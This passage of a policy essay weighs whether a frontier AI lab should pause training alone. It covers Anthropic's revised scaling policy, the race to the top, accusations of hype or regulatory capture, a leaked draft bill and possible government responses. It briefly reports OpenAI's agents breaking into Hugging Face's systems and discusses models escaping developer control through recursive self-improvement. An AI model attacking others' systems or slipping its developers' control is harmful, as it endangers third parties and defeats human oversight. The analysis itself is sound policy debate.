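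Kwa described a pause he found more plausible. The lab first tries every fix it can think of, then learns through private contacts that its rivals have seen similar problems in their own models. Outside evaluators review its evidence, and its chief executive takes a draft policy to Congress, ideally alongside Altman. A reader who liked the private contacts suggested a more reliable version, in which each chief executive would have a button meaning "not worried enough to stop alone, but willing to talk about a pause", and the system would connect any two who pressed it. This would require almost nothing of the labs and would reveal any existing willingness without anyone having to stop first.

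### A move that works only once

One commenter on the June proposal objected that a lone pause is irreversible, can be used only once, and is very unlikely to set off a global pause. The proposal's defender conceded the uncertainty but argued that nobody had a better plan for preventing a catastrophe. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if a lab can pause only once, pausing too early would waste that chance.

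Another commenter therefore wanted to wait until more researchers at more labs were worried. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of working now and would have a 25% chance in a year. Waiting is better only if there is more than a 40% chance that a pause will still be useful by then. For it to be useful, the lab must still be near the front and nobody can have lost control of an AI in the meantime. Since June, events have moved towards the wider concern this commenter was waiting for. More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July letter, by Nolan's count, and Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Anyone who still wants to wait should be able to say how much concern would be enough.

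Whether a pause is irreversible depends on its design. A lab can always restart training, but it may not recover the staff, customers and credibility it lost. A commenter on the June proposal warned that pausing over vague concerns, then restarting with little progress to show, would be a weaker signal than Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model for specific reasons. The proposal's defender replied that losing control of an advanced AI is not a vague concern, and that by the time anyone knows exactly how it will happen, it will be too late to pause.

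Irving's version, written in reply to Scott Alexander's blog post *Against SURA*, tries to keep the pause reversible. The lab stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the people involved to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

A pause should be more persuasive to rivals if the lab says it will resume training if nobody joins. Rivals who refuse would then face a strong competitor again, whereas a lab that stops for good stays out of their way whatever they do. Governments and the public may find the conditional pause less persuasive, because they see a smaller sacrifice from a company that plans to resume training it says could end in disaster. The lab can explain that its rivals would be training anyway, but that is the replaceability argument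 its pause was supposed to overcome.

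## The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic used to promise to stop if its models became too dangerous to build safely. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and its reasons are central to the case for a careful lab staying at the frontier. People who make this case think that a lone pause would achieve little, and that a lab at the frontier does more good by showing its competitors how to be careful.

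### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, if a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were.

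The pledge had an exception that many people missed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and said Anthropic would then try hard to persuade the US government to regulate. So the pledge already depended on what rivals did, but the exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic didn't correct people who thought the pledge was binding.

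In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separates the safeguards it will keep whatever its rivals do, most of which it already has, from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high standard and lower it if competitors were careless, but now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

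Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is the closest thing left to its old pledge, but it will seldom apply while the American labs are so closely matched. It also covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

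In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if its policy doesn't require it. But if a lab doesn't say what would make it pause, governments and competitors can't prepare for it.

### Why Anthropic thinks stopping alone would fail

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This is the replaceability argument again, though Anthropic had also learned other things from trying to follow its own policy for two and a half years.

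A model's danger is hard to demonstrate. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But Anthropic (2026) reported that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies were finished.

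This is a serious problem for using a pause as a signal, because a lab that had stopped at that threshold would have had to tell governments it was giving up billions of dollars over a risk it could neither establish nor rule out. But it's a better argument against promising to stop at a fixed threshold than against ever stopping, since a lab that chooses when to stop can wait until it has clearer evidence to show.

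Anthropic also found that it couldn't meet the highest standards by itself. The strictest security level defined by RAND, an American research institute, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and RAND says that nobody can currently achieve it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, makes the same point in defending it. A lab bound by the old pledge might therefore have had to stop for years. Williams and Freund write that the old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, since doing so could trigger a pause.

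The third reason was political. Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation wasn't looking likely, and Anthropic's announcement describes a climate that favored competitiveness and growth over safety. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be lobbying harder for it. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted action. In their view, a Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. They still came to see the revision more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

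Anthropic's claim that a careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research is less convincing. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, a lab that stopped training would still have plenty to study, at least until its money ran out or newer models behaved too differently from its own.

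### The race to the top

Amodei's positive reason for staying at the frontier is what he calls the race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, benefits from it, and so gives its competitors a selfish reason to copy it. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He says that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for such a practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

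In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this mechanism usually has good effects, but worries that it can mislead competitors about how much a safety practice matters to recruits. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit in there, so they may praise the practice even if it had little to do with their decision.

The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's 2023 policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Without pausing development, Anthropic got roughly the result that supporters of a unilateral pause hope for, in which rivals copy the first lab to act and governments turn the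 practice into law.

However, publishing a framework costs a lab very little. Suppose a competitor would lose $200 million a year in recruits and customers by refusing to copy a practice. It would copy the practice if doing so cost $50 million a year, but not if it cost $2 billion. Admitting outside evaluators was evidently cheap enough to copy, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer within about a day. Slowing down could cost more, because a lab that slows may lose customers to labs that don't. Amodei's September plan reflects this difference. Anthropic would admit evaluators whatever other companies did, but limits on the pace of AI progress would need coordination between companies, and some forms of that coordination would need government support.

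Competitors can also copy a lab that weakens its safety commitments, and if the leading lab has the most influence over its rivals, its bad examples will have more influence too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its AI Safety Newsletter that Anthropic and other frontier companies had progressively weakened their safety commitments as profit incentives grew. It added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lack a robust commitment not to release AI they consider highly dangerous. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

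### Leading also speeds up the field

The race to the top works best when the company pursuing it is in the lead, but Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage this conflict for six years, and has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

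Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and draws its competitors into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards, the "top" that others are supposed to reach, woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore raise its competitors' standards from second place, or from a tie for first, without advancing the frontier as much.

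Whether a careful lab should lead or come second depends on how much more its example reduces risk when it leads, and on how much its leading increases risk by leaving everyone less time for safety work. Nobody has measured either quantity. Suppose the lab's example lowers the chance of a catastrophe by six percentage points if it leads and by four if it comes second. If the lost time adds three points to the risk, the lab should drop back to second place, because leading gains only two points.

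Mowshowitz's reply is a stronger argument for Anthropic slowing down than for it halting training. A lab in second place still sells competitive models and competes with its rivals for recruits and customers, so they have a reason to copy what makes it attractive. They may no longer have that reason if the lab halts its training.

### Wanting the option of a joint pause

In its June essay, Anthropic says that slowing AI down would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences and didn't simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Fortune (2026) noted that the essay appeared as the company was preparing to go public, and some critics saw it as cover for the share sale.

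The essay's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it thought this overstated the gain in productivity. People still did most of the work of deciding what to investigate, but Claude was improving at that too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Its best model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about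 20% of the time.

If AI took over the work of building new models, the rare misbehavior in today's models could compound with each generation until people lost control. Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow down or pause before then, so that alignment research and public institutions can keep up.

Labs in a joint pause would need a way to check on one another, and they would need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Cheating would be tempting, because a lab that kept training in secret could take the lead. It would also be hard to detect, because training uses general-purpose equipment. Governments have solved comparable problems, as in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But they took decades to build the necessary trust and inspection systems, and Anthropic doesn't believe there is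 that much time.

Anthropic treats a unilateral pause as a poor substitute for a joint one, while supporters of a unilateral pause see it as a way to make governments want a joint one. In June, Anthropic proposed to work toward a joint pause by organizing discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies, and by studying verification.

Its September offer to outside evaluators was more substantial, because Amodei regards their access as key to verifying any promise to slow down. A working frontier lab has an advantage here, since evaluators inside a halted lab could confirm the halt but would learn little about monitoring a frontier training run in progress.

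Defenders of Anthropic's approach also argue that the leading lab is the most credible party to propose a mutual pause, since the same proposal from a lab that has fallen behind looks like an attempt to avoid losing. This argument has some merit, but the proposal isn't a costly signal until the leader gives something up, and a leader that keeps racing hasn't yet done so.

### OpenAI's view that no single lab should decide

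OpenAI set out its position in the same week as Anthropic's essay. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should go through democratic processes. On June 8, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed.

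Anthropic objects that a lone pause wouldn't work, while OpenAI's position is about who has the right to decide. OpenAI's position is a weak objection to a lab stopping alone, because such a lab decides only its own pace, and a lab that keeps training also sets its own pace without asking voters.

OpenAI's blueprint also gives the government very little power to slow AI development. Developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, before release. The center could recommend changes but not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In the June 8 plan, Altman and Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals.

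OpenAI's leaders sounded more worried by September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI has also asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourns. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested by February, Semafor reported, that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

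### What staying has to achieve

A lab is justified in staying at the frontier only if the value of the influence it gains by leading, minus the harm it does by speeding up the field, is greater than what it could gain by stopping. Anthropic has published its reasons for thinking this condition holds, but it has not published estimates of the value of staying or of stopping.

The invented figures used earlier can illustrate such an estimate. On those figures, staying in an even three-way race gave about a 67% chance of a good outcome, and an indefinite pause was better if it had more than a 19% chance of bringing binding rules. Now suppose that by staying in the race the careful lab also makes its competitors safer, raising the chance of a good outcome when one of them wins from 60% to 65%, and that this influence disappears if the lab stops.

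| What the lab does by staying | Chance of a good outcome | Chance of success a pause would need |
|---|---|---|
| Only competes | 67% | 19% |
| Also makes its competitors safer | 70% | 29% |
| Makes them safer, and has a 10% chance of winning the same rules by lobbying | 72.5% | 36% |
| Makes them safer, but speeds up the field at a cost of five points | 65% | 14% |

Whether the lab should stop depends heavily on small differences in influence or acceleration. There is fairly good evidence that a leading lab can make its competitors safer, but only through practices they can adopt with little sacrifice. The evidence that it can get governments to adopt rules is mixed. Anthropic said in February that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction with the federal government. Amodei points out that the White House accord in September recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.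 But the accord came after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an attack that Amodei gives as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so the accord can't be credited entirely to Anthropic's example.

The answer also depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. A lab with influence over a handful of American competitors might conceivably help gain that much time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that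 the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

That proposal is for a country rather than a company, but it also relies on stopping first in order to be believed. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the race to the top can't provide it unless it also helps produce a treaty. If Amodei is right, much depends on how quickly a paused lab falls behind, because a lab that kept its influence for a year after stopping would give up much less than assumed in the table.

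## The charge that a pause is marketing or a bid for protective rules

A paused lab can influence a government only if the government believes its reason for pausing, and many people distrust AI companies' motives. In September 2026, after leading AI companies had warned that their own systems could endanger humanity, AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. Critics have offered three answers, and often run them together:

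- Hype: calling a product dangerous advertises how powerful it is.
- Cover: the lab has another reason to stop, such as a shortage of computing power, a failed model or a coming share sale.
- Moat: the lab wants a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect an established company because its competitors find them harder to meet.

Any of these would make a pause weaker evidence of danger. A company that only pretended to see danger would gain more from being believed if the pause brought it hype or protection from competitors, and it would lose less by pausing if the pause served as cover.

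The charges also predict different conduct, so outsiders can partly test them.

| Charge | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | The lab loses little, and its sales or share price may rise | The lab loses customers to better models and stays stopped anyway |
| Cover | The pause ends when the shortage or the share sale does | The lab could have gone on training, and resumes only when it has dealt with the danger it named |
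| Moat | The lab backs rules it already meets, opposes rules that would hurt it, and leaves smaller rivals with most of the cost | The lab backs rules that cost it at least as much as they cost its rivals |

### Hype

The hype charge goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that Amodei helped to build, and held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention by calling its model too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This didn't settle the argument, because both a lab that only wanted publicity and an honest lab that had looked for misuse and found little would have released the model once the publicity faded. When a lab resumes, whether it has dealt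 with the danger it named matters more than how soon it resumes.

Critics revived the charge when Anthropic published its June essay on self-improving AI. The journalist Tae Kim called the essay "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, The Executive Brief's summary of a Business Insider report. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train", Scientific American reported.

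A better version of the charge is that warnings are good for business even when they are sincere. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development*, Anthropic's reputation for caution has paid off commercially and helped it overtake OpenAI as the world's most valuable startup.

Hype is a good explanation for public statements. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the June proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", and Anthropic gave up nothing by publishing it. Hype may also explain small sacrifices, since Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay in November. It is a poor explanation for a full halt, because a company profits from a reputation for dangerously powerful products only while its products are among the most powerful. If Anthropic went a year without a new model, its warnings would mostly promote its competitors' products.

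### Cover

*Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026), an article from The Conversation, makes the fullest case that a pause would be cover for the labs' business problems. It argues that the labs need to recover the enormous sums they have spent, while good training data is getting scarcer and data centers are hard to build fast enough. According to the article, a joint slowdown would let the labs concentrate on profits and give them a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving. In June, other critics suggested more specific motives. Jen Zhu Scott, who runs a company called Power Dynamics, said that Anthropic was running out of computing power and energy. Marcus thought the essay was perfectly timed for Anthropic's initial public offering.

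A shortage of chips can't explain the June essay, because Anthropic didn't stop anything in June. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company wasn't calling for a pause. A plateau doesn't fit what happened next, either. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by November, evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that AI was greatly speeding up AI development.

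The share sale is a better explanation for why Anthropic kept going. On November 19 it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), though Hashim and colleagues put the valuation at $1.3 trillion. An indefinite halt beforehand that lowered the valuation by even a tenth would have cost the owners at least $130 billion. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, made a similar point in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepted that Amodei's concern is genuine but noted that it wasn't strong enough to make him delay going public.

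The hardest charge for a lab to answer is that its pause is cover for a shortage, because a large company is always short of something. Its best defense is to prepare for the next training run before it pauses. If embedded evaluators could confirm that the chips, data and staff were ready, critics would need another explanation for the pause.

### Moat

Kylan Gibbs, who runs the AI company Inworld and used to work at Google DeepMind, described in June how an AI company might protect itself from competitors. If it convinces governments that AI is dangerous, it becomes the company they trust when they write the rules. It can then ask for limits on open-source rivals and on chip exports to China, and for requirements that only large companies can afford. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, worried about the future of open-weight models, which threaten the frontier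 labs' profits because anyone can download and run them. He argued that if the labs frighten governments enough, governments may allow only "trusted developers" to operate.

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other labs to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also predicted that Anthropic would revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

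Two other critics of the June essay made different complaints. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, posted on X a list of signs that a lab is trying to get itself nationalized: it compares AI to nuclear weapons, threatens half of white-collar jobs, warns that self-improving AI could end humanity, and then races ahead anyway. He named no company, but Business Insider thought his target was obvious. Sacks was accusing the lab of inconsistency, not of seeking protection from competitors, since nationalization would take the company away from its owners. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, doubted that a global pause could work and asked whether Anthropic sincerely wanted other people's views. IGP (2026) was more worried that governments would come to treat AI as a weapon, and it didn't accuse the company of seeking protection from competitors.

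### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which allowed a proper test of the charge that the company wants rules to protect it from competitors. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

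Stanciuc (2026) set out the bill's main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

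Small companies would have little to fear from these rules. The draft grew out of a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework covers only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, Chen Yuli (陈玉立, 2026) counts five such companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Chen still thinks the rules would protect them from competition, because a newcomer would face high compliance costs once it grew large enough. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, and 0.04% for one with $50 billion.

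Safety advocates complained that the rules would be too easy to meet. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In September, Karpf had made a related point about embedded evaluators, arguing that if they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

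The draft would also have made models hard to block. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it was not required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Chen noted that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the threshold. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including some that Anthropic had supported, and prevented states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

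The two complaints conflict, because an audit too cheap to be worth anything wouldn't keep a newcomer out of the market. The draft seems to me less a way to keep competitors out than a way to protect all five companies from the states and from Washington. Hashim thinks it shows that Anthropic, having been the target of a capricious government, now wants to protect itself. That is still self-interest, but Anthropic's largest rivals would benefit just as much.

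Anthropic's earlier proposals are a fair standard for judging the October draft. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI roughly as the United States regulates aviation. Either a government agency or private evaluators authorized and inspected by the government would test models. The proposal named four risks that could justify blocking a model, including automated AI research that could speed up the other three. In the October draft, the evaluators certified themselves and automated research was no longer a ground for blocking, although Hashim credits the draft with other useful provisions on that risk and on security. The change fits Karpf's prediction, as does an older episode described in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the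 much weaker SB 53.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that lawmakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wants. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using that power mustn't be so high that the government never does. He wrote that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this missed the main problem. Mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

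A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. He considered the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but because it would override so much state law, he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

### What Amodei proposed in November

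The charge that a pause is a bid for protective rules fits the laws Amodei proposed a month later less well. He wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, a clear change from the October draft, and he thinks obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either of these last two provisions. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agreed with both.

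The speed limit is harder to interpret. It would probably restrict Anthropic more than a slower competitor, but Francesco Bianchi, a professor at Johns Hopkins, had remarked in June that it is convenient for a market leader to ask for a freeze. Whether a limit helps the leader depends on what the law restricts. If it caps how capable a model can be, competitors can catch up once the leader reaches the cap. If it caps how quickly each company can improve, a leader with a three-month advantage may keep it for as long as the law lasts. A leader that lobbied for a cap on capability would therefore be accepting a rule that hurts it.

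The charge that Anthropic wants protective rules is strongest on China. Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain Chinese AI development, including one on chip security. The bills would burden Chinese developers, and Anthropic would face less competition. But they would also help Anthropic's American rivals, and people with no stake in any AI company support them on national security grounds.

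Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act offers another test. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets a federal floor for AI rules and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, which brings it close to what Amodei says he wants. In June he promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's own proposals. If the company spends as much on a bill it didn't write, the charge that it wants rules to protect it from competitors will look much weaker.

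### Suspicion from safety advocates

Many safety advocates distrust Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. They believe its warnings and accuse it of failing to act on them. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the share sale, accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about while using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It adds that the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules. Hiscott and Hendrycks write that the Center for AI Safety led the statement and that more than 1,000 people have signed it. The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls Anthropic's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless.

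In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), one of the signatories, says that leaders of AI companies excuse themselves by claiming that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He isn't sure whether that excuse is ever good enough, but he is confident that anyone who sincerely relies on it owes it to the public to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. By that standard, organizing discussions about a joint pause is far too little.

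The signatories want very different things. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The leaders of PauseAI also signed. An indefinite halt would address Soares and PauseAI's main complaint, that Anthropic keeps racing, but it would not satisfy Verdon. A costly signal can therefore win back people who think a lab is too reckless, but it may only confirm the suspicions of those who think the danger is invented.

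Some critics see the warnings and the lobbying as parts of one strategy. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) described the October draft as an attempt to calm fears that Anthropic's own staff and executives had stirred up. Amodei answers such accusations by saying that Anthropic has kept warning about AI and supporting regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. This shows the company was willing to put up with criticism, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up revenue.

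### Why bad motives would not make AI safe

Even if every charge in this section were true, the danger could still be real. In the earlier example, an audience that put the danger at 20% raised its estimate to about 30% after seeing a pause. If it then learned that the lab would have paused anyway to hide a shortage of chips, it should go back to 20%, not down to zero, because it has learned only that the pause wasn't evidence of the danger.

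AI labs may benefit when people fear AI, but that doesn't change whether the incidents they describe happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, regardless of what the labs hoped to gain by talking about it afterwards.

Critics who think the danger is small have to argue about AI itself. IGP does this by citing its own research against the idea that self-improving software would become an autonomous, all-powerful system. It also points out that humanity has survived the three years since the 2023 open letter and that unemployment is only 4.3%. This second argument is weaker because the letter's signatories were mainly worried about systems more powerful than those of 2023.

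People can also agree about a company's motives but disagree about the danger. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that he didn't really see the cause for concern about self-improving AI. In November he signed the same statement as Soares, who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone.

A lab's motives matter when a government decides how far to trust evidence that only the lab can see, and whether to let the lab help write the rules, but a government that distrusts the lab can still act on the danger. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks. ARI (2026) and its co-signatories concluded that the government should set binding safety standards itself,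 require independent audits and let states go further. A government that suspected a pausing lab of wanting protection from competitors could do the same, and write stricter rules than the lab had asked for.

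## The fear that governments would back the lab's rivals

A government could also respond to a pause by finding another supplier. Some people expect that a state competing with China would see a halted lab as a lost national asset and try to replace it. The government would then fund companies that hadn't paused, and those companies would gain the lab's customers and influence.

Axios reported in July that American labs and policymakers both fear that slowing down alone would cede the lead in AI to China. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues against stopping on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If Anthropic did stop, officials could quote him to justify replacing it.

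A pause is a worse bet if the government responds by backing the lab's rivals. In the invented example used earlier, an indefinite halt needed a 19% chance of bringing binding rules to be worthwhile, and a failed halt left a 60% chance of a good outcome. If the government's support speeds up less careful labs and lowers that 60% chance to 55%, the halt needs a 29% chance of bringing binding rules.

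### What American law allows

The mildest response would be for the government to buy from another company. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon in August, but the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) still accepts that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Giving rivals more computing power would be harder, because private companies own most of the chips. The government could offer federal land for data centers, faster permits or bigger contracts. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards national defense, also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. Rivals might get more computing power without government help, since cloud companies could rent them the paused lab's unused chips.

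A harsher response is to treat the lab as unreliable and shut it out of other companies' government work as well. Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, which an appeals court has read to include anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function. A halt to training fits both definitions badly because it doesn't sabotage or manipulate the lab's existing models. A lab that also withdrew those models from the government would be easier to exclude.

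The government could also compel the lab to supply its models. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders, and willful refusal is a crime. The government could plausibly use these powers to keep a paused lab's existing models available, but forcing the lab to train a new one would be much harder. The act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a lab that had stopped training could argue that it no longer supplies new models, though a court might not accept that.

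The government's most severe response would be to take control of the lab, which the president probably couldn't do without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover of the lab, but the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, which would be enormous for a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November. The government would get the lab's models and equipment, but its researchers could resign, though that would matter less if AI were already doing most of the research.

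### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The nearest real case is a dispute over how the military could use Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the California court, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It wouldn't allow lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude couldn't yet do this reliably, or mass surveillance of Americans, because it believed AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

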